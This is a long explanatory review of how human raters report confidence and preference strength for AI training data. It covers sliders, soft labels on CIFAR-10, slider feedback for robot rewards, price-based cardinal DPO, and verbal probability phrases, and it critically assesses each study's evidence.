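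The best compromise was a line of alternating light and dark grey bands. It gives the same information as eleven tick marks but distorted the answers no more than a plain line did. This surprised the researchers, who recruited another 80 people and got the same result. The shading seems to matter, because answers clustered at the edges of bands with outlines and no fill, as they do at tick marks.

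Excess answers at the ends of the line are a bigger problem for confidence than for most opinions. In the grey task, the black end received 10.9 times the expected number of answers, both with and without tick marks. Part of this excess may come from differences between monitors and from the software, which counted any click beyond the end as a click on the end. With the live display, the black end received 14.9 times the expected number.

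A probability of 100% means that the rater can't be wrong, whereas 100 on a satisfaction scale is only a little more than 97. If a developer converts confidence into a difference in value with the Bradley-Terry formula, moving from 50% to 59% raises the difference by 0.36, moving from 90% to 99% raises it by 2.4, and 100% would require an infinite difference. The sliders in these experiments were 600 pixels wide, so only six pixels separated 99% from 100%. A slip of the hand there changes the calculated difference far more than the same slip in the middle, so developers who use slider positions as probabilities need to cap them below 100%.

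### Phones, and typing instead of sliding

Many crowdworkers and nearly all ordinary users can answer on a phone, where sliders are smaller and fingers cover the handle. In the insurance survey, 17% of people who started on a phone quit before the end, compared with 11% on tablets and 4% on computers. Buskirk and colleagues found no clear difference in drop-out between the input formats, so the slider wasn't the cause. Respondents chose their own devices, so phone users may already have been busier or less patient. But when the handle started at the right, phone users skipped more questions than computer users.

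Other studies also find differences between devices, though not always the same ones. Maineri and colleagues found that the starting position influenced phone users more and the numeric display influenced them less, so they rounded less. In *Sliders, visual analogue scales, or buttons* (Toepoel and Funke, 2018), people on computers skipped the fewest questions and people on tablets the most. Sliders led to more skipped questions and lower average scores than buttons. If a developer's specialists answer on computers and its users answer on phones, a difference in their reported confidence could therefore come partly from the devices.

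A text box has no handle or tick marks, but people round more when they use one. Simas (2024), in *Comparing slider scales to textboxes for survey responses*, had people answer 15 questions on a scale from 0 to 100, either all with sliders or all with text boxes. People who typed used 8.0 different numbers on average, compared with 11.1 for people with sliders. The slider answers were also higher on 14 of the 15 questions. Thomas, Kyung and colleagues (2019), in *Slider Scale or Text Box*, had found a similar pattern when they asked people how much they would pay. They concluded that people who type judge an amount by its distance from the bottom of the range, while people with a slider also look at the top, which pulls their answers upwards.

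Brucks and Levav found that sliders pulled answers back towards the start, but they compared sliders with buttons, while the other studies compared sliders with typing. These results can both hold if typed answers are the lowest, slider answers in between, and button answers the highest. A 70% from a slider and a 70% from a text box are not interchangeable, so a dataset that mixes formats should record which one each rater used.

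Nine of the questions in Simas's experiment had correct answers because they asked what percentage of Democrats, Republicans and independents supported each of three policies. Respondents using text boxes were significantly less accurate than those using sliders on six of the nine. That is some evidence for sliders, but their upward pull on answers will improve accuracy wherever people tend to guess too low. It could reduce accuracy where people guess too high, such as among raters who already overstate their confidence.

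As an attention check in the same experiment, Simas told people to leave one question blank or leave its slider where it was. Of those with text boxes, 90% did so, compared with 60% of those with sliders. The slider figure rises to 78% if answers of zero count as correct, to allow for people who may have touched the handle and been unable to reset it. A "leave it if you don't know" instruction therefore seems less reliable with a slider than with an empty box.

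### Probabilities for ambiguous photographs

Collins and colleagues asked raters to type their probabilities, and then measured what a model gained from them. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, such as truck, frog and ship. An earlier project had collected labels from about 51 people for each image in the CIFAR-10 test set, with one label per person. Collins and colleagues wanted to know whether a few people who stated their uncertainty could replace those 51.

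They recruited 248 raters and gave each of them 25 images, plus two repeats as a check. This produced 6,200 soft labels for 1,000 images, or about six per image, in a dataset called CIFAR-10S. They mostly chose images on which the earlier raters had disagreed. For each image, the form asked for:

1. the most probable category, with a probability from 0 to 100;
2. if the rater wished, the second most probable category, with its own probability;
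3. any categories that the image was definitely not.

It also asked raters to consider how 100 other crowdworkers might answer, because earlier research had found that this makes people's answers more representative. The raters' probabilities may therefore reflect both their own doubt and how much they expected others to disagree.

Suppose that a rater gives truck 70% and automobile 20%. The simplest rule spreads the remaining 10% evenly over the other eight categories, so that each gets 1.25%, including frog. The other rule uses the third question. If the rater has ruled out all six animals, airplane and ship split the 10%, and the final soft label is 70% truck, 20% automobile, 5% airplane and 5% ship. When raters gave one or two categories the full 100% but didn't rule out all the rest, the researchers moved about 10% to the categories left open.

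They then trained image classifiers of three designs on 7,000 images. Only 900 of these had the new soft labels, and the rest kept their official single label. They scored each classifier by the cross-entropy between its probabilities and the soft labels on images it hadn't seen. Cross-entropy rises when a classifier gives a low probability to categories that people considered likely, so lower scores are better.

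Classifiers trained with about six raters per image did as well as those trained with about 51. When training used one rater's label at a time, the cross-entropy, scored against labels from the earlier project, was 1.28 with the new labels and 1.29 with the old ones. The advantage of soft labels was greater with very few raters. With only one rater per image, the classifiers also performed much better on images that the researchers had deliberately altered to mislead them.

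The raters were fairly consistent. About 7% changed their most probable category when they saw an image again, and the rest changed the probability they gave it by 6% on average. Their first choice matched the official category 84% of the time, and one of their top two did 92% of the time.

### What the extra time bought

Collecting full answers from six raters can cost more than collecting single labels from 51. The full form took a median of 32 seconds per image, while a single label in the earlier project took about 1.8 seconds. Six full answers therefore take 192 seconds per image, compared with about 92 seconds for 51 labels. At the $8 an hour that Collins and colleagues paid, the full answers cost about 43 cents per image and the labels about 20 cents. They acknowledge that the advantage of using fewer raters is unclear when time is taken into account, although the 1.8 seconds excludes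 the training that the earlier raters received.

They suggest that the method may suit fields such as medicine, where it is hard to recruit many annotators. I agree when few people are qualified, for example when only six radiologists can read a certain kind of scan, so asking 51 is impossible. But the method is a poor fit when radiologists are short of time, because the form takes 18 times as long per answer.

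The researchers also estimated what each part of the form contributed by leaving out some of the information before training. They assumed that each of the form's five inputs took the same time:

| Labels used for the 900 images | Rater time per image | Cross-entropy on the earlier project's labels | Cross-entropy on the new soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 51 raters, one category each | 92 s | 1.293 | 2.459 |
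| Six raters, top two categories, no probabilities | 77 s | 1.300 | 2.448 |
| Six raters, top two with probabilities | 154 s | 1.287 | 2.437 |
| Six raters, top two with probabilities and ruled-out categories | 192 s | 1.281 | 2.355 |

Stating probabilities doubled the estimated time but improved the scores by only 0.013 and 0.011. The margins of error are at least 0.06, so the gain could be zero. Ruling out categories improved scores more on the new labels, but the researchers had built those test labels with the same ruled-out categories, which favours classifiers trained that way. The figures support the conclusion that naming the two most likely categories gives most of the benefit, and in less time than 51 single labels. This is more modest than Collins and colleagues' own conclusion that probabilities provide a useful signal.

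Even that may overstate how much the raters' doubts contributed. In an earlier comparison, the official single labels gave a cross-entropy of 2.03. Replacing them with uniform labels, which contain no information about the image, lowered it to 1.60. On images this ambiguous, making a classifier less certain improves its score, so part of the gain from human soft labels must come from this effect.

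Label smoothing, a standard technique, has a similar effect without any extra work from raters. It takes a little probability from the official category and shares it equally among all ten. At the 5% setting used here, the official category gets 95.5% and each of the others gets 0.5%. Against the earlier project's labels, smoothing did better than the human soft labels on calibration and on resistance to misleading images, but worse on cross-entropy (1.37 against 1.28). Against the new labels, the human soft labels did better on all three measures, though only barely on calibration. Smoothing gives all the other categories the same probability, so only human labels can show that a blurry truck could be an automobile but not a frog.

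These results apply only partly to comparisons of chatbot answers. Naming the two most likely categories works because it narrows ten options to two. When a rater is comparing only two answers, naming both rules nothing out, so the rater can express uncertainty only by reporting a degree of confidence or declining to choose. Naming the top two should be more useful when the list is longer, such as six candidate answers or a dozen types of harmful content.

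### A slider for every category

In a follow-up, *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals* (2022), Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues, including Collins and Bhatt, tested whether including more doubt in the labels is better. They collected more than 500,000 slider judgements of how well each of the ten categories described an image, from "not at all" to "completely".

In theory, such labels are much richer. A single label gives nine comparisons, because it shows that one category fits better than each of the other nine. A full set of ten different values also ranks those nine, which gives 45 comparisons in total. In practice, classifiers improved as labels became softer up to a point, then got worse. On images like those in the training set, moderately soft labels worked best, whether they came from Collins and colleagues' form or from averaging many single labels. The full slider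 labels were the noisiest, but they helped more on images that differed greatly from the training set, where knowing how categories relate is more useful.

The wording of the slider question also mattered. In another part of the study, 1,759 people rated how typical each image was of its category, from "Not at all typical" to "Extremely typical". Sucholutsky and colleagues treated the rating as the probability of that category and spread the rest over the other nine. With 80 training images per category, these labels gave a cross-entropy of 2.10, which was worse than the 1.80 from plain single labels. The other human soft labels scored between 1.67 and 1.70. Typicality is a poor stand-in for probability because people can be sure that an untypical example, such as a penguin, belongs to its category, in this case birds. A slider from 0 to 1 yields probabilities only if raters are asked for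 them. The same problem arises when raters are asked how "strongly" they feel about an answer and the reply is stored as confidence.

In simulations by Sucholutsky and colleagues, soft labels were the better choice when there were few items to label, and single labels were better when there were many items and categories and cost was the main concern. The simulations assumed that a soft label over ten categories costs ten times as much as a single label. In Collins and colleagues' study, a soft label took about 18 times as long as a single label, even though raters gave probabilities for at most two categories, so soft labels are probably worth collecting in fewer projects than the simulations suggest.

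## Sliders and prices for how much better one option is

A rater can be 75% sure that A is better without saying how much better it is. Developers need to know this when improving one thing makes another worse. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of a system that can take a safe action with a mediocre result, or a risky one that usually goes well but occasionally ends in catastrophe. Ranking the three results isn't enough to choose between the actions, because the choice depends on how much worse the catastrophe is than the mediocre result. Preference strength also lets developers infer comparisons that no rater made. If A beats C by 8 and B by 2, then B must beat C by 6.

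### A slider between two robot trajectories

*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) studies a robot that brings a customer a drink. The robot has to learn which drink the customer wants, how fast to move, and whether to carry the drink over a pan or behind it. A rater watches videos of two trajectories (paths the robot might take), P and Q, and places a slider between them. A value of +1 means a strong preference for P, −1 means a strong preference for Q, and 0 means no preference. The researchers call this scale feedback.

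To learn from the slider, the robot needs a rule that links positions to rewards. Wilde and colleagues assume that the position is proportional to the difference in reward, until the slider reaches its end and stays there:

$$\psi = \frac{r(P) - r(Q)}{\alpha\,\delta}, \quad \text{cut off at } -1 \text{ and } +1$$

Here ψ is the slider position and δ is the largest gap in reward between any two trajectories. The saturation parameter α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that gap at which this rater pushes the slider all the way.

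Suppose the largest possible gap is 10 and the rater's α is 0.6. The slider then reaches its end at a gap of 6. If P is better than Q by 3, the rater puts the slider at 3/6, or 0.5. Gaps of 6, 7 and 10 all put the slider at +1, so its position doesn't distinguish them. A rater with the same tastes but an α of 1 would put the slider at 0.3 for a gap of 3. The robot therefore has to estimate each rater's α along with their preferences.

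Real raters are less exact, so the model adds a normally distributed random error with standard deviation σ to the position and rounds the result to the nearest step. The studies with real raters used steps of 0.1, which give 21 positions. Steps of 1 leave only three answers: P, "about equal" and Q. The same formula covers both sliders and choices, so the researchers could compare the two on the same terms.

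### What a slider position rules out

The robot's reward function is a weighted sum of features, such as speed and the height of the arm, and learning a rater's preferences means finding the weights. Suppose speed and height are the only features, and P is 2 units faster than Q, with the arm 1 unit higher. P's reward minus Q's is then twice the speed weight plus the height weight.

If the rater simply chooses P, this sum must be positive, which is true for half of all possible pairs of weights. If the rater instead sets the slider to 0.5, and would move it to the end for a gap of 6, the sum must be exactly 3. The pairs that satisfy this form a single line on a graph of the two weights. Weights of 2 for speed and −1 for height fit, and so do 1 and 1. Weights of 5 and −1 fit the choice but not the slider rating, because they would make P better by 9.

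A further answer narrows the line to a point. Suppose that in another pair one trajectory is faster by 1 and lower by 1, and the rater again marks 0.5. Only the weights 2 and −1 fit both answers, whereas two choices would have left a wedge of the plane. Without knowing where the rater's slider saturates, the robot could infer only that the two gaps are equal. That still fixes the ratio of the weights at 2 to −1, which is all the robot needs to pick the best trajectory.

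Wilde and colleagues prove that the worst candidate left after a series of slider answers can't be further from the truth than the worst one left after choices, because every set of weights that fits a slider answer also fits the corresponding choice. The proof depends heavily on the assumption that raters make no errors. The researchers set the noise level σ to 0.35 for real raters, based on the answers of three pilot participants. A rater with that much noise whose true position is 0.5 would mark exactly 0.5 only 11% of the time, but would land on P's side 90% of the time. A robot that treated every position as exact would therefore usually rule out the true weights, but it would usually keep them if it recorded only the side.

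For this reason, the method used in the experiments gives each candidate set of weights a probability and raises or lowers it with each answer, rather than ruling weights out because of one noisy answer. Only experiments can settle whether sliders still beat choices under these conditions.

### Simulated drivers and real raters

In the main simulation, a car had to learn to drive from simulated raters who weighed ten features, including lane keeping, smoothness and distance from another car. Wilde and colleagues drew 71 random sets of weights and combined each with four values of α. They set σ to 0.1, much less noise than they later assumed for people. They measured success mainly by alignment, which is 1 when the learned weights have the same proportions as the true ones and around 0 when the two are unrelated.

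The software picked each pair of trajectories in one of three ways. One of these, information gain, chose the pair whose answer was predicted to reduce uncertainty most. After 20 queries, it gave an alignment of .77 with choices and .86 with the slider, compared with .64 and .75 for random pairs. (A table in the appendix gives slightly different figures, including .79 and .90 for information gain.) According to that table, ten slider answers improved alignment about as much as twenty choices, so in this simulation a slider would save raters time if each answer took less than twice as long as a choice.

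The practical gain was smaller, because weights can be somewhat wrong and still lead to the right trajectory. Driving by the weights learned from choices with information gain already earned 97% of the best possible reward, and the slider raised this to 100%.

Wilde and colleagues then ran two studies in which people trained the drink-serving robot online. The first had 18 participants and compared sliders with choices using randomly chosen pairs. The second had 14 and used information gain to choose the pairs. For each method, participants answered ten queries, watched the trajectory ranked highest after this training, and rated how well it fitted their preferences. They also answered ten more slider queries, which the researchers used only to test the robot's predictions.

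| Measure | Choice, random pairs | Slider, random pairs | Choice, information gain | Slider, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of held-out answers (log-likelihood, closer to 0 is better) | −51.2 | −36.2 | −46.0 | −28.8 |
| Satisfaction with the final trajectory (1–5) | 3.9 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Ease of answering (1–5) | 4.5 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Expressiveness (1–5) | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

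The slider predicted held-out answers significantly better in both studies, but participants found choices significantly easier. Neither satisfaction nor expressiveness differed significantly. The researchers were surprised that people didn't find the slider more expressive, since that was the reason for offering it. They suggest that satisfaction didn't differ because ten queries of either type were enough to find a trajectory people liked, and that a harder task might show a difference.

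If the prediction scores are natural logarithms, as is usual, giving each of the 21 positions the same probability would score about −30. The robots trained on choices scored worse than that, so they must have made confident predictions that turned out wrong. The robot trained on sliders with random pairs also scored worse, and only the one trained on sliders with information gain scored slightly better.

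One likely cause is how the model interprets a choice. Under the rounding rule, a rater says "about equal" whenever the slider would have been less than halfway to the end, which in the worked example covers every gap below 3. The robot therefore infers a large gap from "P is better", but real people often pick a side over a small difference. This did no harm in the simulation because the simulated raters followed the rule, and a version without the "about equal" option did slightly worse. If the same rule governed the user studies, it would have put the choices at a disadvantage.

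The held-out answers were also all slider answers. A robot trained on sliders learns how far a rater tends to push the handle, which helps it predict further slider answers even if it has learned nothing more about the rater's tastes. Wilde and colleagues considered a similar objection and reanalysed their first study with a mixed set of three slider answers and three choices, after training on seven queries instead of ten. Training on sliders still gave better results (p < 0.05). This weakens the objection, but half of that set still consisted of slider answers, and six answers per person is very few. A set of choices alone would be a fairer test of whether the robot had learned the rater's preferences.

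Rating chatbot answers also differs greatly from this robot task. The researchers chose the robot's eight features in advance, but nobody can list the features that make an answer good. Raters of chatbot answers also don't know how large the gaps will get, so someone who gives +1 to an early pair has no higher score left for a later pair with a worse error. The handle's starting position and tick marks affect ratings on this kind of slider too.

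### A strength that training treats as a probability

Developers can also collect a strength rating and then train on it as if it were a probability. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Wong and Lin, 2020) proposed a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for no preference, so that raters could express how much better one clip of a simulated robot was than another. The paper then used the rating as the probability in the Bradley-Terry formula to train the reward model. An answer of 0.87 therefore pushes the model towards a difference in reward at which 87% of raters would choose that clip. If a rater is certain that one clip is slightly better and marks 0.6, training treats the answer as if the rater were only 60% sure.

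Cao and colleagues computed the answers on the scale from the simulator's true rewards, so no person used it in their experiments. Their formula depends on the reward of the better clip and not on the difference between the two. If rewards are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, two excellent clips with rewards of 0.90 and 0.88 get an answer of 0.95, which is close to an absolute preference. Two poor clips with rewards of 0.30 and 0 get only 0.65, although the difference between their rewards is fifteen times as large.

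Cao and colleagues report that robots trained this way earned more reward than robots trained on plain choices. This is unsurprising because each answer contained the true reward of the better clip. The result doesn't show that a person's judgment of how much better one clip is would help.

### Why choices can't settle trade-offs between prompts

Whitfill and Slocum argue that data on how strongly raters prefer one option is necessary for training language models, not just a way to speed up learning. Their theorem, that no training method can always find the best model from choices alone, has a short proof.

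Suppose model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question and model 2 writes the better email. Two developers, one building a health service and the other a writing tool, agree on both judgments but disagree about which matters more. If each developer records only which answer is better on each prompt, their data will be identical. Any training method will then give both developers the same model, even though one wanted model 1 and the other wanted model 2. More comparisons don't help, because the two developers would agree on those as well.

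Trade-offs like this occur in training. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test items through a run of direct preference optimization (DPO), the average result improved, but 27% of the items ended up worse than at the start. The data held no information about how important each item was, so the trade-offs were made without it.

The theorem shows that choices sometimes fail, but not how often. It also assumes that each choice correctly reports which answer is better, so it doesn't cover attempts to infer strength of preference from how often raters choose an answer. Whitfill and Slocum reject those attempts on other grounds, including the spelling-error example. Finally, the theorem applies only to comparisons between answers to the same prompt. If the developers could say which of the two improvements matters more, that bare choice would settle the matter.

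### Asking for a price

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy, which comes from economics, is to ask raters for their willingness to pay. For each pair of answers, the rater states the most they would spend to get the better answer instead of the worse one. Unlike a slider, a price has no fixed upper limit. It also has a meaningful unit, because an improvement worth $5 should be worth five improvements at $1 each, while a 5 on a five-point scale may not be worth five times as much as a 1.

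The only change to training is that developers fit the difference in reward between the two answers to the stated price, by minimising the squared error, instead of making the raters' choices as probable as possible. The researchers prove that this finds the best model if the data cover every prompt and every pair of answers, and if each price equals the true difference in value. They also derive a version of DPO that uses prices, which they call cardinal DPO.

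They hired five raters, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, for about $15 an hour, and collected more than 25,000 judgements on pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic. The raters said that stating a price made each item take 6–10% longer. Nobody seems to have timed them, but even if the real increase was several times larger, it would still be small compared with the extra time that Collins and colleagues' probability form took.

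One rater in the dataset valued an improvement at 6.34 where the better answer listed common data structures and the worse one was only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". Another improvement got 0.13 because both answers explained the term "nuclear family" and one was a little more formal and informative. A form that records only choices would store each of these as one win.

### What training gained from prices

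Whitfill and Slocum ran the most direct test of whether using prices favours the model people want. They built pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. Raters chose the better answer to each prompt, put a price on how much better it was, and said which model they preferred overall. Across 401 cases, cardinal DPO, which uses the prices, favoured the rater's preferred model 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO.

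The two methods agreed in all but 48 cases, so choices were usually good enough. In those 48, cardinal DPO, which uses prices, was right 91.7% of the time, and ordinary DPO, which uses choices, was right 33.3% of the time. These figures add up to more than 100% because either answer counted as right if the rater liked both models equally, which seems to have happened 12 times. In the other 36 cases, cardinal DPO was right 32 times and ordinary DPO 4 times.

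This is the paper's best evidence for prices, with two reservations. The people who judged the models as a whole had also priced the individual improvements, and they may have added up those prices to stay consistent. The researchers also piloted several designs and expanded the one that looked promising, which tends to exaggerate an effect.

The gain was larger in a simulation where a reward model supplied exact differences in value as labels. A language model trained on those differences earned 50% more reward than one trained only on which option was better, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than ordinary DPO did after 14,000. But the labels contained no human error, and the reward model that produced them also scored the results, so the simulation shows how much perfect prices would help.

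With the real prices, the gains were modest. Whitfill and Slocum trained a language model with 7 billion parameters in both ways and tested it on pairs it hadn't seen:

| Test | Ordinary DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the answer the rater preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, with each pair weighted by its price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, with each pair weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
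| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As the theory predicts, cardinal DPO gets no more pairs right overall than ordinary DPO, but it does better on the pairs that matter and worse on matters of style. The researchers take this as a sign that ordinary DPO gives too much weight to polish.

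The scores themselves are less encouraging. Random guessing would score 50%, so neither model had learned much about the raters' preferences in general. The results also varied greatly with the training penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a weaker penalty, cardinal DPO reached 65% on the unweighted test and ordinary DPO 50%. With a stronger one, both fell to 34%, well below chance. Cardinal DPO was never behind on the weighted tests, but swings of this size make a lead of three or four points hard to trust. The style figures match 6 and 5 out of 9, so that comparison may rest on very few pairs.

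Whitfill and Slocum stress that cardinal DPO wins 55% more often on Arena-Hard. That is a gain of 2.1 percentage points, to a win rate of less than 6%, and the paper gives no margin of error. The two models scored about the same on tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as MMLU.

### Hypothetical money and rescaled prices

Raters stated prices but never paid them. Whitfill and Slocum acknowledge that an ideal study would sometimes take raters' money and give them the better answer. They defend stated prices by citing research in experimental economics that, in their reading, shows real and hypothetical payments don't differ greatly. A general tendency to overstate wouldn't harm training anyway. If every rater doubled every price, the ratios between improvements, which determine the trade-offs, would stay the same.

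Exaggeration would distort the results if raters exaggerated more on some prompts than on others. They may overstate what they would pay to correct medical advice, because a high price seems responsible, but give an honest price for a smoother sentence. Prices could also be too low, because the instructions asked what "you" would spend but the prompts came from other people. A rater without children might truthfully pay nothing for the right dose of a child's medicine. The theorem concerns what the developer values, and a developer who serves millions of users cares about that dose whether or not the rater does.

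The claim that $5 is worth five times $1 also holds best for small sums. A rater on $15 an hour can easily pay 50 cents for a better email, but can't pay $500 to avoid a poisoning that is a thousand times as bad as getting the worse email. Raters' budgets limit the prices they can give, even though the form doesn't, so prices are least accurate for the large differences they were meant to measure.

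Two raters may put different prices, such as $2 and $20, on the same strength of preference. To compare raters, Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's prices by the standard deviation of those prices. This keeps each rater's trade-offs the same, because all of that rater's prices are scaled by the same number, but it assumes that different raters' prices should be equally spread out.

Suppose one rater gets only questions of style, with prices that vary by about 15 cents, and another gets only medical questions, with prices that vary by about $15. After each price is divided by that rater's typical variation, a 30-cent improvement from the first and a $30 correction from the second both count as 2. This treats a smoother sentence as equal in value to a safe dose, which is the error that prices were supposed to prevent. The five raters each judged different pairs, so the training data had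 no overlap that could reveal the error. With about 5,000 pairs each, assigned at random, the raters would all get a similar mix of questions and the problem would mostly disappear. It would remain in full in a project that gives each specialist their own subject or each user a handful of items.

The dataset also mixes two scales. Raters sometimes valued improvements in money and sometimes relative to a reference improvement, which was given the value 1. The researchers included both kinds of answer to make the dataset larger. The reference method avoids hypothetical payments, so a comparison of the two would have been useful.

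The raters were also inconsistent, agreeing with one another about 67% of the time on a small set of shared items. When participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 75 of their own comparisons, they preferred the same answer in only 68% of them. If a rater's preference can switch within days, the exact price attached to it can't mean much. Prices can still separate a "#NAME?" error from a small improvement in tone, and they are probably most useful for such coarse distinctions.

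### Asking which comparison is easier

If raters can only make coarse distinctions, they don't need to give numbers. In *Comparing Comparisons*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use a "distinguishability query", which presents two pairs of trajectories at once. The rater says which pair's trajectories are easier to tell apart, then picks the better trajectory in that pair only.

Suppose the rater finds A and B easier to tell apart than C and D, and prefers A. The developer learns that A is better than B, and that this difference is larger than the one between C and D. The rater is still only making choices, but they are choices between differences, so enough of them reveal the differences' relative sizes. Kaufmann and colleagues note that under reasonable assumptions, ranking comparisons by strength determines all the underlying values except for the zero point and the unit. Asking this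 kind of question across prompts could therefore provide the information that Whitfill and Slocum's theorem shows is missing, without using prices.

The rater also gets to skip the harder pair, which Feng and colleagues expect to save effort. A plain-language summary of *Comparing Comparisons* goes further, reporting that in tasks where robots learned to move or handle objects, the system learned faster than earlier methods and asked questions that were easier to answer.

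When raters compare walking robots, the pair that is easier to tell apart probably has the larger difference in quality. This often fails for written answers, because a misspelt word is easier to spot than a dangerous dose. An honest rater who is asked which pair is easier therefore picks the one with the misspelling, and training treats that pair as having the larger difference in quality. For chatbots, it would be safer to ask which improvement matters more, although the rater would then have to study both pairs, so the method would no longer save effort.

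### Tiers with stated gaps

Raters can also judge how much better one group of items is than another, instead of comparing single pairs. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) have a person sort demonstrations of a robot's behaviour into tiers, such as good, bad and very bad. The person then states the relative sizes of the gaps between tiers, for instance that the gap between bad and very bad is four times the gap between good and bad.

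Sorting is efficient because every item in a higher tier counts as better than every item in a lower one. One experiment used three tiers of 60 demonstrations each, so sorting 180 items gave 10,800 comparisons. With three tiers, the person has to state only one ratio.

The stated gaps enter training through a change to the Bradley-Terry formula. Before comparing two items, the method subtracts a margin m from the value of the better one:

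$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B) - m)}}$$

With no margin, a difference of 3 gives a 95% chance of choosing A. With a margin of 2.9, the same difference gives 52%, and it takes a difference of 5.9 to reach 95%. Training adjusts the values to make the stated order probable, so a larger margin pushes the two tiers further apart. Papadimitriou and Brown try several sets of margins and keep the set whose learned rewards have the ratio the person stated.

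In their test, a point had to reach a goal while avoiding two zones, with a penalty of 10 for entering one and 100 for entering the other. From the tiers alone, the method correctly identified both zones as places to avoid, but it didn't capture how much worse the second was. Adding the ratio of four considerably improved its estimates of the penalties.

As in many studies of preference strength, no person supplied the ratio; Papadimitriou and Brown computed it from the true rewards. The worse zone carried ten times the penalty, but the correct ratio was four, because the method uses the gap between the average rewards of whole demonstrations, and those averages also depend on how the point moved and how long it spent in each zone. A rater judging how serious each violation was would naturally answer "ten times", and the method would then set the gap between the tiers far too wide.

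## Uncertainty expressed in words

Few people think of their own doubt as a percentage or a ratio. The rater who half-remembers the dose of a child's medicine would more naturally say "probably A". A form can collect such words in three formats:

- a fixed list, from which the rater picks a phrase such as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely";
- a free sentence, such as "Probably A, but I only half-remember the dose. The storage advice is definitely right";
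- a written reason for the choice, such as "A's dose looks closer to the one on the leaflet", which leaves the reader to infer the doubt.

A fixed list of phrases is quick to use, but a list of three can't distinguish 65% confidence from 85%. The main advantage of a list over a percentage is that it can include options that aren't probabilities, such as "I can't judge this".

Raters can explain why they are unsure when they answer in their own words. They may not know the subject, may find the question ambiguous, or may see almost no difference between the two answers. A rater might report 60% confidence in any of these cases, but the developer should find a specialist in the first, rewrite the question in the second, and record a tie in the third. Raters can also point to the part of an answer they doubt, such as the dose but not the storage advice in an answer about a medicine.

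A written reason gives other people something to check, such as a leaflet the rater mentions. But a rater who mentions no doubt may be certain, or may have doubts they didn't think to mention.

### What people mean by "likely" and "possible"

Training requires numbers, so someone has to convert words like "probably" into numbers. This is easier if people agree on what the words mean. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tested whether 94 people in the United States whose first language was English agreed. The researchers wrote 60 statements that no outsider could check, so that participants' own knowledge wouldn't affect their answers, and combined them with 14 expressions of uncertainty in sentences like "Maria believes it is likely that her boss owns a blue car".

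Participants rated how probable the speaker thought the statement was, from 0 to 100 in steps of five. Each judged 28 sentences, two for every expression, which gave 188 answers per expression.

On average, stronger expressions got higher numbers. But the most common answer to an expression made up only 27.6% of the replies on average, and one person's answer matched another randomly chosen person's only 17.6% of the time. Some of these mismatches are trivial, since 75 and 80 count as different answers. A participant's average for an expression differed from the group's by about nine points, which is a better measure of how much people disagreed.

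The meanings of some common words vary much more. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tabulates 115 expressions from earlier studies of human readers. In one of those studies "likely" meant 72% on average, and in another the middle half of the answers ran from 55% to 85%. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people communicate doubt, gives a range of 17% to 89% for "possible", with an average of 42%. That average is misleading because people's answers form two groups, one near zero and one near 50%, according to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026). Presumably some people take "possible" to mean "I can't rule it out" and others "it could go either way".

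Suppose Ana writes "likely" when she is 55% sure, Ben writes it when he is 85% sure, and a developer converts every "likely" to 70%. Comparing two answers, Ana writes that A is likely to be better and Ben writes that B is. After conversion, Ana's chance that A is better is 70% and Ben's is 30%, which average to 50%, a tie. Their actual estimates were 55% and 15%, which average to 35%, so B should have been ahead.

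The error also affects pairs that only Ana or only Ben judges. In the Bradley-Terry formula, 70% corresponds to a difference in value of 0.85, but Ana's 55% should have given 0.20 and Ben's 85% should have given 1.73. Ana's preference therefore enters training about four times too strong, and Ben's about half as strong as he meant.

### Phrases with official definitions

Some organisations avoid this problem by defining their terms, but their definitions differ. NATO's standard for intelligence reports defines "likely" as a probability of 60–90% and "unlikely" as 10–40%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "unlikely" as 0–33%.

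Readers often ignore the official definitions of probability phrases. *Verbal Probabilities* (2019) describes an online experiment in which 924 people read statements containing phrases from the US intelligence standard, with the official ranges shown in several ways or not at all. The match between readers' interpretations and the standard was 66% when the range was printed in brackets after each phrase, compared with 32% when no ranges were shown.

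A rating form could do the same by labelling a button "likely (60–90%)". The experiment tested people reading such phrases, not people choosing them to express their own doubt, but a range on the button should help both. The words would be little more than labels on a coarse numeric scale. This is probably an advantage for a fixed list, because Ana and Ben would have to pick different buttons.

### How the subject changes the meaning

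The same person can also mean different things by one phrase. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Wallsten and colleagues found that people read an expression as a higher probability when it described a common event than when it described a rare one. Ulmer and colleagues summarise this line of experiments, which Wallsten began in the 1980s.

Later experiments found that the severity of a condition also affects how people interpret probability words. People thought "possible" deafness was more probable than "possible" insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. One explanation is that listeners expect a doctor to soften bad news out of politeness, so they adjust the probability upwards.

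Both effects could distort a rater's comments. "There may be a mistake here" could mean 40% when the rater is checking a model that often makes mistakes and 10% when the model rarely does. "This might be dangerous" may express more concern than "this might be misspelt". A table that gives "might" a single value would miss these differences.

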